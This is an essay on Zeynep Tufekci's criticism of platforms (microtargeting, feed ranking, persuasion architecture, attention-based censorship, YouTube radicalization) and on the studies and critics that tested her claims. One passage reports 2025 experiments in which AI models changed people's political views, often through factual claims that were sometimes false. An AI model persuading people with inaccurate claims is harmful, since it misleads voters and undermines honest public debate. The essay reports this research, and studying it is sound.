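# Zeynep Tufekci's influence on technology criticism, and the critics of her work

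## Tufekci's main ideas about platforms, 2012 to 2018

Zeynep Tufekci is a Turkish-born sociologist at Princeton University and a columnist for the *New York Times*. She studies how digital technology affects politics, and has criticised Facebook, Google (including its subsidiary YouTube) and Twitter since the early 2010s. Tufekci recounts in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), her book on protest movements, that she grew up in Turkey after the 1980 military coup, when the state controlled radio, television and the newspapers, and worked as a programmer at IBM in the early 1990s. She later studied protest, visiting Zapatista areas of southern Mexico in 1997, analysing a survey of more than a thousand participants in Cairo's 2011 Tahrir Square protests, and interviewing protesters in Istanbul's Gezi Park in 2013. She had watched activists use the platforms to get round censors and was hopeful about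 them at first. Her criticism starts from the problems those activists met afterwards.

### The 2012 op-ed on campaign data

Microtargeting means sending different messages to different people based on data about each of them. Older campaigns aimed at districts, or at broad groups such as women over fifty. According to MIT Technology Review, Barack Obama's 2012 campaign treated the electorate as individuals it could measure one at a time. A campaign gathers data on each voter, uses a statistical model to score how likely that person is to vote or to change sides, and then decides whom to contact and how. Pacific Standard's *Obama's Not-So-Big Data* describes one Obama tool, the Optimizer, which matched the voters the campaign wanted with the television programmes they tended to watch, so that the campaign could buy cheap slots on small cable channels.

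Just after Obama's re-election in November 2012, Tufekci published "Beware the Smart Campaign" in the *New York Times*. The campaign manager, Jim Messina, had boasted of a $100 million investment in technology and 66,000 computer simulations a day, according to the passage reprinted on Election Law Blog. Tufekci asked whether this was good for democracy in the long run, as she put it in *My NYT Op-Ed*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Her main worry was that the new methods manipulated people more effectively than the old ones. In the extract quoted in Hot Air's *Beware the smart campaign* (2012), she wrote that much decision-making is emotional and that the campaign knew this. It had field-tested pictures of the president's family as early as 2007 and showed them at every opportunity.

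She was also uneasy about secrecy. A television advertisement reaches everyone watching, and American law made political sponsors identify themselves. On Facebook, only the people a campaign had picked saw its message.

In a 2018 interview with Frontline, the American public television documentary series, she described a "huge backlash" from Silicon Valley and from senior people on Obama's data and social media teams. Some told her she was out of her mind. Others agreed that the tools were horrible but said both parties were in a race to use them. A third group said the tools would always favour their side, because Republicans did not believe in science and so could never hire data scientists. This is her own account, given six years later. The third group overlooked that a party short of data scientists could buy the skill from Facebook, as she said Donald Trump's campaign did in 2016. One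 Facebook product, Lookalike Audiences, lets an advertiser upload a list of, say, 1,000 supporters and ask for more people like them in Michigan.

Within days, Princeton CITP's blog published a milder response, *Smart Campaigns, Meet Smart Voters* (2012), which predicted that voters would adapt by using ad blockers and other anti-tracking tools. Such tools can limit tracking through a web browser, but they do little about data that users have typed into a platform themselves. Pacific Standard raised a different doubt, that people frequently overstate how precise and effective campaign data is, and researchers have argued about that ever since. A profile on MediaWell, a Social Science Research Council site, nevertheless credits the op-ed with helping to make Tufekci one of the most prominent academic voices on the subject.

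### Computational agency

Software called a recommender system chooses most of the posts and videos people see on a platform. Tufekci's usual example is Facebook's News Feed. She told Frontline that a user with 200 friends may have a thousand or more posts waiting and only five minutes to spend. The software uses what Facebook knows about the user to estimate which posts will keep her on the site, and puts those at the top. It doesn't technically hide the others, but the user will never scroll down to post number 1,993. The software then uses her clicks and likes to choose what to show her next.

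In a 2015 law journal article, "Algorithmic Harms Beyond Facebook and Google", Tufekci used the term "computational agency" for software that makes judgments with no single right answer, and so acts as a decision-maker rather than a calculator. Anyone can prove that a payroll program got a salary wrong by checking it against the contract, but nobody can prove in that way that a feed put the wrong post first. A friend's engagement, a war and a charity appeal have no correct order of importance, so Facebook's engineers choose something they can measure, such as time on the site, to decide the order.

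Two Turkish cases in her book help show why judgments of this kind are harder to contest than errors. In 2015 Instagram and Facebook took down journalists' photographs of elderly Kurdish women at a legal rally, apparently under a rule against supporting the PKK, the Kurdish insurgent group. The journalists could see that their pictures were gone, so they complained loudly on Twitter, and the company put the pictures back. Two years earlier, when Turkish television ignored the Gezi Park protests, everyone could see that they were missing from the evening news, and people marched to the stations' doors to demand coverage.

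A personalised feed shows different users different things, so an activist whose post gets no response cannot tell whether the software buried it or her friends were not interested. Many users do not know that an algorithm controls their feed. Tufekci cites a small American study in which 62.5 percent of participants were unaware of this, and when she asked a class of 20 students how Facebook ordered their posts, two knew.

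Her fullest example is Ferguson, Missouri, where a police officer shot and killed Michael Brown, a Black teenager, on August 9, 2014. By the evening of August 13, the police had met the protests with armoured vehicles and snipers, and had arrested two national reporters in a McDonald's. Twitter still showed posts in chronological order, and Ferguson was the main topic among the thousand or so people Tufekci followed there. Her Facebook feed was full of the Ice Bucket Challenge, in which people filmed themselves tipping iced water over their heads to support research on ALS, a fatal nerve disease. When she switched the feed to chronological order, which Facebook made difficult, she found that her Facebook friends were discussing Ferguson too.

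Tufekci wrote in *What Happens to #Ferguson Affects Ferguson*, an essay on the protests, that "algorithms have consequences". Her book explains that Facebook's users had one quick way of responding to a post, the Like button, and few people will press Like on news of a dead teenager. The ranking also favoured video, comments and posts that mentioned other people, which suited the Ice Bucket Challenge, a video in which friends named other friends. These differences then grew, because a post ranked slightly lower at first reaches fewer people, draws fewer responses and sinks further. Tufekci calls this an "algorithmic spiral of silence", and says it made no difference whether Facebook's programmers sympathised with the protesters.

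The evidence that Facebook's algorithm ranked Ferguson lower begins with one person's feed and similar reports from others, and outsiders had no access to the ranking formula. In 2016 Facebook released an internal document, already leaked to the *Guardian*, in which the Ice Bucket Challenge was far ahead of Ferguson in August 2014. Tufekci takes this as indirect confirmation, though the figures could also mean that more people posted about the challenge. Her claim became stronger over time. In the book she writes that the algorithm "may have" ranked Ferguson lower, but a year later she told Frontline that it was "effectively suppressing and censoring" the story. In that interview she also gave a protest livestream 400,000 viewers, where the book has about 40,000. The book also states that Ferguson broke through to national attention only because Twitter offered a large platform without algorithmic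 filtering, though a page later she calls this a possibility worth pondering. Her evidence doesn't establish the stronger claim, and some national journalists were already in Missouri because of tornadoes.

### Persuasion architecture

Tufekci says nobody at Facebook set out to bury news of the Ferguson protests, but her 2017 TED talk, *We're Building a Dystopia Just to Make People Click on Ads*, is about people who do want a particular result. It starts with the sweets beside a supermarket till, which the shop puts at a child's eye level so that the child will whine just as the parent is about to pay. She calls this a persuasion architecture, an environment arranged to steer people's choices. Its reach in a shop is limited because only so much fits beside the till, every customer passes the same display, and it mostly works on people who have small children with them.

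Those limits do not apply online. Tufekci gives the example of a company selling plane tickets to Las Vegas. In the past, it would have guessed at likely buyers, such as men between 25 and 35 or retired couples. With machine learning, it supplies data on people who bought such tickets before. The software finds patterns that set those buyers apart and uses them to score new people. The patterns are stored in matrices with perhaps millions of rows and columns, which even the programmers cannot read.

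Tufekci then imagines that the software has found it easier to sell Las Vegas tickets to people with bipolar disorder who are about to enter a manic phase, when many overspend or gamble. She names no company that has done this. In support, she says a computer scientist told her that he had predicted the onset of mania from social media posts, before clinical symptoms appeared, but had not published the work. An unpublished result from an unnamed researcher is weak evidence. Her stronger point is that if a system did work like this, neither the seller nor the buyer would find out that it was targeting ill people at their weakest moment.

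She then moved from tickets to votes, since the software works the same way for both. Trump's campaign had said that it used Facebook posts visible only to chosen recipients to discourage some groups from voting, including African-American men in cities such as Philadelphia. Facebook had also run an experiment on 61 million Americans during the 2010 midterm elections. Some saw a plain election-day notice, while others saw the same notice with small pictures of friends who had voted. Researchers who checked the voter rolls credited the pictures with about 340,000 extra voters, or roughly one for every 180 people in the experiment. They measured whether people voted, not whom they voted for. But Tufekci said that about 100,000 votes had decided the 2016 presidential election, and she asked how anyone would know if a platform chose to turn out only one candidate's supporters. The talk also included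 her complaint that YouTube kept recommending more extreme videos, which she developed in a 2018 essay.

Tufekci argues that either Facebook is a half-trillion-dollar con whose advertisements do not work, or its influence should worry everyone. This leaves out a third possibility, that the advertisements sell enough products to justify Facebook's share price but change few votes.

She concluded that people should most fear "how the people in power will use artificial intelligence to control us", and called robots running amok "a distant threat". She thought Orwell's *1984* was the wrong guide, because people who live in terror know it and resist. A government that nudged each citizen through a private screen, she argued, might meet no resistance because nobody would notice.

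### Attention as the scarce resource

Tufekci's work on protest led her to argue that when speech is abundant, power lies in deciding what gets noticed. A government can therefore control what people know without a targeting system, by the cruder method of steering attention. Tufekci (2013) proposed attention as a category of its own in the study of social movements, where scholars had tended to treat it as part of the study of mass media. In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), she calls attention oxygen for movements and redefines censorship as the denial of attention by any means.

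Tufekci gives an example of the old means of censorship failing. In December 2011, Turkish jets killed 34 Kurdish smugglers near the village of Roboski, and the television stations withheld the news while they waited for instructions from the government. The journalist Serdar Akinan flew there at his own expense and posted a phone picture of the line of coffins. It spread on Twitter, and within hours the stations had to report the deaths.

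Governments learned from defeats like this. Tufekci describes a chain that runs from information to the will to act, then to protest, and finally to a lasting movement. Blocking cuts off the information, but one person with a way round the block can undo it. Flooding leaves the information available and weakens the will to act. The authorities or their supporters put out rival stories, hoaxes and accusations until ordinary readers, who have jobs and no means of checking, give up. A government only has to leave people confused enough to stay at home, which is easier than persuading them to act, as a movement must. Working Library's *Twitter and Tear Gas*, a reader's notes on the book, highlights her comparison of flooding to a denial-of-service attack, which knocks out a website by sending it more connections than it can handle.

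Tufekci's best evidence comes from China. A Harvard team tracked millions of Chinese social media posts and found that censors left up harsh criticism of the government but quickly removed anything that might bring people together to act. The same team found that the state's paid commentators posted in bulk at sensitive moments to change the subject, and mostly did not argue with critics. Tufekci interprets the 2014 Hong Kong protests similarly. She thinks that after an early burst of tear gas won the students sympathy, the authorities held back, left the internet on and waited for the protesters to tire. She infers this strategy from its results, and she grants that the movement's bitter internal debates and its inability to change tactics helped end it.

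Tufekci brought the argument to a general readership in January 2018 with a *Wired* cover essay, *It's the (Democracy-Poisoning) Golden Age of Free Speech*. It opens in 1960, when Turkish officers who had just seized power let a football match go out live on the radio but kept guns trained on the announcer, the only voice they needed to threaten. Econlib's *Caligula's Wish* (2018) reprints the passage. Today, Tufekci wrote, the most effective censorship involves "meddling with trust and attention, not muzzling speech itself", through harassment campaigns and floods of disinformation. She wrote that remedies would involve hard trade-offs, and she wanted them decided politically, much as the United States had once outlawed lead in paint.

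*Wired Thinks Free Speech Has Been Tried and Failed*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, described Tufekci's Wired essay as a new form of an old authoritarian urge and took it to mean that free speech no longer deserves special respect. Tufekci's list of matters for law seems narrower. It covers surveillance, data collection, harassment, algorithmic decisions and the channelling of attention, and most of it concerns what companies do with data. But the objection has force on the channelling of attention, because a law on that would give the state some say in what people see.

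Her three ideas all relate to the platforms' business model. Facebook and Google make money by holding people's attention and selling access to it. They rank content to hold attention, so their software makes editorial judgments that nobody can inspect. They profile individuals to sell access, and political campaigns can use those profiles just as retailers do. Anyone with enough staff can also exploit a ranking that rewards whatever gets a reaction by producing such material in bulk. But the problem has a different source in each case. In Ferguson it was a badly chosen signal, in the Las Vegas example it is a paying customer, and in China it is a government that pays commentators. A remedy for one may therefore not work for another. The public record of political advertisements that Tufekci says she called for after the 2012 election would expose the paying customer, but it would not have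 fixed the signal in Ferguson, and it would not reveal paid commentators who post as ordinary users.

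## How the ideas spread, and the dispute over the power of online persuasion

Scholars of online persuasion have cited Tufekci for particular points, mostly about hidden ranking, without adopting her full vocabulary. *The Architecture of Algorithm-driven Persuasion* (Rose and MacGregor, 2021) draws on her work more than most. It quotes her 2015 article on computational agency at length to explain how a platform filters what each user sees, and again to explain why users cannot inspect the filtering. It takes the term "persuasion architecture" from a 2018 paper by U. Pascal, although its title sounds like Tufekci's TED talk.

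Rose and MacGregor's version of the idea is more exact than Tufekci's and has six parts. A platform collects data on an audience, software sorts the audience into segments, the persuader prepares a message for each segment, and the platform delivers it. Repetition and sharing then reinforce the message, and the persuader measures what people did and adjusts. Tufekci's example of the Las Vegas tickets is mainly about the sorting. Rose and MacGregor think a single message does little without reinforcement, however well it is targeted.

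*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) cites Tufekci once, in a footnote. The footnote lists her 2014 paper "Engineering the Public" and one by the law professor Jonathan Zittrain as early warnings that targeted influence would reach politics, after a warning by the privacy scholar Alan Westin in 1967. The paper uses none of her terms, but two of its examples closely resemble hers. One is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. The other is a psychiatrist whose advertisements appear only to people who seem depressed, at the hours when they feel worst.

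Tufekci's term "persuasion architecture" covers a shop's display of sweets as well as a targeted advertisement, so the term alone doesn't identify which kinds of steering are wrong. Susser and colleagues also supply this missing distinction. They define online manipulation as using information technology to influence a person's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides, whereas persuasion is an open appeal that people can weigh for themselves. Manipulation does some harm even if it leads people to eat better, because they no longer understand why they chose as they did.

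Writers on journalism noticed her too. Tow Center's *Reluctant Critics*, a chapter of Sara Watson's 2016 report on technology criticism, names her and Kate Crawford as academics among the "more helpful and subtle contributors" to the field, but doesn't discuss her concepts. The report's syllabus, in Tow Center's *Part V*, lists her 2015 op-ed on Volkswagen's cheating software as an example of constructive criticism. These documents show that people in several fields read her, but not that she changed what those fields believed. The scholars had plenty of other sources for the same worries.

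### Older versions of the ideas

Tufekci's argument about attention starts from a scarcity that the economist Herbert Simon described decades earlier. He wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", because information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. Simon was concerned with how organisations should design their information systems, whereas Tufekci applied the point to protest movements and to governments that deliberately flood people with information.

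MIT Technology Review's *Technology and Persuasion* traces the idea of designing computers to change behaviour back to B. J. Fogg at Stanford in the early 1990s. Fogg called it "persuasive computing", a name that later widened to "persuasive technology". The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in 1999 that software code governs what people can do, much as a building's walls do.

The marketing consultants Bryan and Jeffrey Eisenberg were using the phrase "persuasion architecture" as the name of their method more than ten years before Tufekci's talk. According to Publishers Weekly, they divided shoppers into four types, "methodical", "spontaneous", "humanistic" and "competitive", and wrote a scenario to lead each type to the point of sale. The TextbookRush listing for their 2006 book describes both brothers as inventors of Persuasion Architecture, "patent pending". Tufekci may have got the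 phrase from them or come up with it independently. She added machine learning, which replaces the four handmade types with patterns that nobody can read, and extended the idea from shopping to politics.

### The Sidewalk Labs affidavit

Tufekci's most direct attempt to influence a decision was an expert opinion (Tufekci, 2019) supporting the Canadian Civil Liberties Association's court challenge to Quayside. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned this district for 12 acres of Toronto's waterfront, with sensors in places such as homes, traffic lights and rubbish bins. It hoped to extend the same ideas to more than 800 acres.

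She granted that the plan had attractive features, such as walkable streets and mixed-income housing. Her main argument was that the company had made conflicting promises. It said it would protect residents' privacy and also give other firms access to the data, after removing names and other identifying details. But people can often restore the names by matching one set of records with another. She cited a study of Singapore in which MIT researchers compared anonymised phone records with anonymised transport records. They could match about 17 percent of people using a week of data, and more than 55 percent using a month. Sidewalk Labs could remove more detail, which would make the data less useful to other firms, or keep the data to itself, which would strengthen Google. Tufekci found no discussion of this trade-off in the documents.

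She also doubted that anyone could meaningfully consent. The company proposed putting up signs in public places to tell people about the sensors, and she called such signs "decrees that only serve to inform". A resident who refused might be unable to use buses that adjusted their routes to waiting passengers. The plans did not explain what would happen to visitors, delivery workers or children. People also can't agree to consequences they can't foresee. Users of Strava, a fitness app, had consented to share their running routes, and the combined map revealed the location of military bases.

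The part closest to her work on persuasion is about what she calls computational inference, the use of machine learning to work out things that people never disclosed. In one study she cites, software analysed more than 40,000 Instagram photos from 166 people and identified signs of depression better than human raters. She imagines a company that uses data from Toronto to learn how people's walking changes when they are depressed, deletes the data, and then uses the finding to make predictions about people elsewhere, whom Toronto's consent rules would not protect.

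Tufekci's affidavit offers better evidence than her TED talk for the claim that software can detect mental illness. It cites published studies, including one on detecting bipolar depression from location data, whereas the talk relied on an unnamed scientist's unpublished work on mania. But one of the studies had only 166 participants, and evidence that software can detect an illness does not show that anyone can use it to exploit people who are ill.

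Most of the affidavit is about privacy, and its argument doesn't use the term "persuasion architecture". The affidavit is strongest as a list of questions Sidewalk Labs had left unanswered, although the company published its full plan only in June 2019, a few weeks after Tufekci wrote. The company dropped the project in May 2020, blaming the economic uncertainty of the pandemic, so we can learn little about her influence from the outcome.

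### Criti-hype

The main objection to this kind of criticism is that critics believe companies that tell customers and investors their software can steer people, and then repeat the claim as a warning. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, named this "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the term to AI and social media, and suggests that people who warn of ruin often have something to sell. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects it with the writer Cory Doctorow's mockery of the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps pitching to investors.

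It is unclear whether Vinsel had Tufekci in mind, but the objection applies to some of her work. Her 2012 op-ed relied on an Obama campaign manager's boast about his computer simulations, and her TED talk relied on the Trump campaign's own account of its efforts to discourage Black voters. She had no independent evidence in either case that the methods worked.

Cambridge Analytica, which worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, claimed to hold up to 5,000 pieces of data on each of more than 220 million Americans. Its executives also claimed to have won the election for him by swaying only 40,000 voters in three states. Rose and MacGregor report that researchers disagree about whether the firm gave Trump any real advantage, and that some consider its claims mostly marketing. In the affidavit, Tufekci mentions the firm only as an example of what can go wrong when a platform shares data with outsiders,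 a point that doesn't depend on whether the firm changed any votes.

The objection also largely doesn't apply to two of her three main ideas. A feed that buries the news from Ferguson does harm by omission, and flooding works by exhausting people, so neither has to persuade anyone. Her third idea, persuasion architecture, does depend on the power of persuasion, so the experiments are relevant to it.

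### What the experiments found

Tufekci often cites Facebook's 2010 experiment with election-day notices, which was a real test rather than a sales claim, although Facebook employees helped run it. About 60 million users saw the notice with their friends' pictures, 600,000 saw it without them, and a control group of 600,000 saw no notice. The researchers could match 6.3 million users to public voting records.

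Of the estimated 340,000 extra votes, the notice with pictures produced only 60,000 directly, or one for every thousand people who saw it. The other 280,000, more than four-fifths of the total, came from people influenced by friends who had seen it. These effects on turnout don't show that Facebook could change anyone's opinion of a candidate.

Tufekci worried that a platform might show such a notice only to one side's supporters. Rose and MacGregor compare the 340,000 with the roughly 80,000 votes in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin that decided the 2016 presidential election. This comparison overstates the danger, because the 340,000 were spread over the whole country. Those three states have about 9 percent of the population, so their share would be about 30,000, and perhaps half that if only one side saw the notice. A single notice of this strength would not have reversed the result,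 but it could have decided a closer election, such as Florida's in 2000. A platform could also repeat the notice or make it more prominent.

Changing voters' minds looked even harder. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments on American campaigns with nine of their own. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had zero effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Most of the experiments tested visits, calls and letters, and few tested online advertising. They also found exceptions, including one that helps Tufekci's case. Campaigns could sometimes persuade voters when they put unusual effort into identifying those who were open to it.

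Selling things is easier than changing votes. Rose and MacGregor describe how the makers of Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around to catch virtual creatures, charged McDonald's and other sponsors for each player the game brought to them. Of 375 people interviewed in five countries, 46 percent said they had bought something at a place the game had taken them near. Such interviews can't show what the players would have spent anyway. Buying a drink while out walking is also a much smaller step than voting for the other party, so success in selling is poor evidence that similar methods can change votes.

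The 2018 estimate is out of date because it came before software that can hold a conversation. In December 2025 a team led by Kobi Hackenburg published three experiments in *Science* in which 76,977 British participants each talked with one of 19 AI models that tried to change their view on one of 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and whether it had personal information about the participant. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing the instructions made them up to 27 percent more so. Personalisation added less than one percentage point. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

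A second team, which included David Rand and Gordon Pennycook, published a study of real elections in *Nature* the same week. Participants talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The shift towards Harris was roughly four times the measured effect of advertisements in the two previous presidential elections. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The models relied mainly on factual claims, some of them false, and were much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use any.

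These results weaken both sides' arguments. Machines can change political opinions, and by more than the sceptics of 2018 had reason to expect, so Tufekci was not just repeating advertisers' sales claims. But the method differs from the one she described, in which the persuader knows the target's secret weakness and stays hidden. The models in these studies needed little or no personal data, and the participants in the *Nature* study knew that they were talking to an AI that might try to persuade them.

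The participants had also agreed to take part, whereas a campaign would have to get voters to spend several minutes with its chatbot. The people most willing to do so may already support the campaign. Tufekci's argument about attention may be a better guide here than her argument about targeting, because a company that already has people's attention would not face this obstacle.

### Changing the business model

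Tufekci has proposed changes to the industry as well as criticising it, and most of her proposals concern how platforms earn their money. In 2018 she argued that Facebook, Google and Twitter shared a business model that had become more harmful over time, and asked whether it had to be that way. The companies say they must target advertisements because the alternative is to charge users. According to IAPP's *Why social media platforms could change their data surveillance tactics*, she replied in *Wired* that this is an excuse, since Netflix and Amazon Prime show that people will pay for online services. She accepted that collecting personal data is convenient for the companies, but wrote that the United States could outlaw it, as it had outlawed lead in paint.

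In her essay on free speech earlier that year, Tufekci called the public demand that the companies fix everything "fundamentally mistaken", and pointed out that American law had already limited how far landlords could intrude on tenants and phone companies could monitor customers. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, she warned against defending the advertising model just because Musk was behaving badly. She asked for regulation, industry self-regulation and "different business models". She thought telling people to leave social media was no answer, because it would keep shaping events whether or not they used it.

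Netflix is an imperfect comparison because a subscriber gets the same films however many other people sign up, while a social network becomes less useful to everyone when those who can't or won't pay leave. A subscription model would remove the advertisers who want to find vulnerable buyers, but the company would still have a reason to keep people hooked, because users who stop visiting soon stop paying.

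A ban on data surveillance would do more, and would protect the residents of a place like Quayside whether or not targeted persuasion works. But the 2025 experiments suggest that it would be a limited defence for elections. If a chatbot can persuade a stranger by producing a great many claims, denying it data about that person will hardly weaken it.

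## The claim that YouTube radicalizes viewers, and the studies that tested it

The claim of Tufekci's that researchers have tested most is that YouTube's recommendations push people towards extremism. She mentioned it in her 2017 TED talk and set it out in full in *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (Tufekci, 2018), a *New York Times* essay published that March. During the 2016 campaign, she had played videos of Donald Trump's rallies to check some quotations, and YouTube then began to recommend and automatically play white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened a second account, watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and let the recommendations play, which led to conspiracy theories about secret government agencies and the September 11 attacks. Videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

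She attributed this to Google's need to hold people's attention. She argued that software built to keep people watching could steer them toward extreme videos without anyone at the company intending it, because viewers are drawn to something stronger than what they started with. She compared YouTube to a restaurant that keeps serving sweeter and fattier food until its customers' tastes adjust and they ask for more.

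Tufekci wrote that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century", called her explanation a suspicion, and added that Google was reluctant to share data with researchers. A few paragraphs later she dropped the qualification and wrote that YouTube "leads viewers down a rabbit hole of extremism". Her supporting evidence came mainly from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation and from Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer. Chaslot had found that viewers who started from either candidate's videos were much more likely to end up at a pro-Trump video than a pro-Clinton one, which is evidence of a political slant rather than a drift towards extremes.

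The essay combines four claims that need different kinds of evidence:

- recommendations become more extreme as a viewer follows them;
- they draw in ordinary viewers who were not looking for such material;
- watching it changes what those viewers believe;
- the pursuit of watch time is the cause.

Most of the research is about escalation to more extreme videos and which viewers are drawn in. Much of it consists of audit studies, which test a recommender system from outside.

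### Comment histories

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues tracked users through their comments. They collected 72 million comments on 330,925 videos and sorted the channels into four groups: mainstream media; the "Intellectual Dark Web", podcasters and academics who discuss subjects such as race and IQ; the "Alt-lite", who flirted with white supremacist ideas but disowned them; and the "Alt-right", who embraced them.

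The researchers tracked people who in 2017 had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos. A year later, about 12 percent of those they could trace, more than 60,000 people, had commented on an Alt-right video. Commenters on mainstream media channels were much less likely to do so. Fewer than 1 percent of them left three or more comments on Alt-right videos, compared with 3 to 4 percent of the Intellectual Dark Web and Alt-lite commenters.

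So some people did move towards the far right, but researchers can't tell from comments what moved them. A commenter might have followed a recommendation, a link on another site or a friend's advice. Commenters are also a small and unusual part of the audience. Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, pointed out that the psychologist Jordan Peterson's most popular video had 4.7 million views and only ten thousand comments, and that some people comment just to provoke.

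Ribeiro's team also collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019. Alt-lite videos were easy to reach from the Intellectual Dark Web, but alt-right videos were reachable only through YouTube's channel recommendations, not its video recommendations. This finding fits poorly with Tufekci's account, in which white supremacist videos started playing by themselves.

### The dispute over logged-out data

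Mark Ledwich, an Australian programmer, and Anna Zaitsev, a researcher at Berkeley, reached the opposite conclusion from Tufekci. They collected the recommendations that appeared beside videos from 816 political channels and estimated how often YouTube sent viewers from one type of channel to another. Most of this traffic went from fringe channels to mainstream ones, including Fox News, and almost none went to white nationalist or conspiracy channels. They found partial support for the idea that YouTube recommends similar channels to a channel's viewers, but none for the idea that it shows people more extreme content than they would otherwise seek out.

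But they had collected the data without logging in, so YouTube had no viewing history to work from. Quartz reported that Tufekci replied, "LOL to anyone pretending to study recommendation algorithms without being logged in". The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained the objection more fully. He argued that radicalization, if it happens, happens to a person over time, as the software responds to that person's choices. A study without real users therefore needs a model of how users behave, and this one had none. Tubefilter quoted him as saying, "Whatever they measured, it's not radicalization." Narayanan and his students had spent a year on the problem and concluded that outsiders had no good way to study it quantitatively.

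Ledwich and Zaitsev answered that nothing in the YouTube engineers' published description of the system suggested that it treated users with accounts very differently. They also cited conspiracy theorists who were complaining that YouTube sent their audience to Fox News. The first answer is weak because, as McCann noted in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, the engineers' own papers list a user's viewing history among the things the system takes into account. He thought the results were useful if applied only to new, anonymous viewers. Zaitsev told a reporter that she and Ledwich didn't really claim YouTube deradicalizes people, although Ledwich had made that claim on Twitter.

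Tufekci was right about the flaw, but it also affects evidence on her own side. In Noahpinion's *The YouTube Nazi Panic was just another moral panic*, the economics writer Noah Smith observed that Chaslot's data were not personalized either, and that critics of Ledwich and Zaitsev had not complained about that. Ribeiro's team also collected recommendations while logged out. Tufekci's own experiment used accounts with a history, but it was one person's experience.

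### Supply and demand

The political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips questioned whether the algorithm deserved so much attention. In *Right-Wing YouTube* (2022), first circulated in 2019, they argue that YouTube made political video cheap to produce and easy to find, so people whose views were further right than anything on television could finally watch something that suited them. In a response to the paper, Ribeiro (2019) quotes a summary of this argument, "the audience already existed", and agrees that they had touched on a key issue.

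Munger and Phillips also found that viewing of far-right videos had been falling since mid-2017, well before YouTube changed its recommendations. Smith takes this as evidence against Tufekci, reasoning that if YouTube radicalized people, these videos should gain viewers every year. But the decline doesn't rule out radicalization, because total viewing also depends on how many people lose interest. A recommender could draw some people in while more were leaving. Tufekci's experience with the Trump rallies also dates from 2016, before viewing peaked.

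In the blog post *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, Munger tested the claim on the famous case of Caleb Cain, a lonely young man who became far-right on YouTube and later left the movement. The *New York Times* made a podcast about him. His radicalization began when YouTube recommended a video by Stefan Molyneux, a far-right broadcaster. Munger asked how different the algorithm would have had to be to prevent this. Molyneux was popular, and Cain could have watched all his videos in a row without any further recommendations. Munger estimated that between 2013 and 2017 YouTube had plenty of far-right videos in the style Cain liked and hardly any left-wing ones, so any system that matched viewers to their tastes would have sent him the same way.

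Munger doesn't name Tufekci, but his charge resembles the criti-hype objection. He argues that critics who treat the algorithm as all-powerful repeat what YouTube's chief executive wants people to believe. He also thinks the theory appeals to journalists and academics because it implies an easy remedy, in which Google accepts lower profits and they regain their old influence.

The two accounts are more similar than they seem. Munger accepts that Cain did not start out as a xenophobe, and Cain's story begins with a recommendation. If "demand" includes a taste that a person doesn't know he has until a video satisfies it, then serving that demand is much the same as what Tufekci described. Munger and Tufekci disagree more about remedies. Changing the recommendations would do little about a shortage of rival videos, and Munger advises activists to make better ones.

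The Internet Governance Project, a research group, made a similar point about supply in 2019. It didn't name Tufekci either, but it criticized the Chaslot data she had relied on, in which 55 percent of recommendations helped Trump and 16 percent helped Clinton. The database held 382 videos of Trump's speeches and 18 of Clinton's. The group inferred that Trump's supporters had uploaded far more videos, and that the algorithm had, if anything, reduced the imbalance. This inference doesn't hold, because a database of videos that YouTube recommended can't show how many videos each side uploaded.

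### What real viewers watched

Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied actual users by examining the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020) found no trend towards more extreme videos within a viewing session. People who watched far-right videos also visited far-right sites elsewhere, which suggests that they were already interested in such material.

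According to Smith, Tufekci quickly dismissed this study because it had no data on what YouTube recommended. One of its authors replied that she had ignored the finding that few people reached right-wing videos by clicking from other videos. "Few" understates the study's figure, which a later paper puts at 36 to 39 percent for alternative and extreme videos. Tufekci's objection was sound for a reason that Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* explains. When someone watches more and more right-wing videos, a record of what they watched can't show whether YouTube is offering more of them or offering a mixture from which that person always picks the right-wing ones.

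Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) filled this gap in the later paper, *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*. They recruited 1,181 Americans who agreed to install a browser extension. The extension recorded the videos participants opened and the recommendations YouTube showed them between July and December 2020. Most participants had also answered questions in 2018 that measured hostility towards women and resentment of Black Americans.

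Only 15 percent of participants watched anything from an "alternative" channel, a broad category that included Joe Rogan's podcast, and 6 percent watched anything from an extremist one. Eighty percent of the time spent on extremist channels came from 0.6 percent of participants. People who scored high on hostile sexism in 2018 watched far more of both types of channel. About half of all visits came from outside YouTube.

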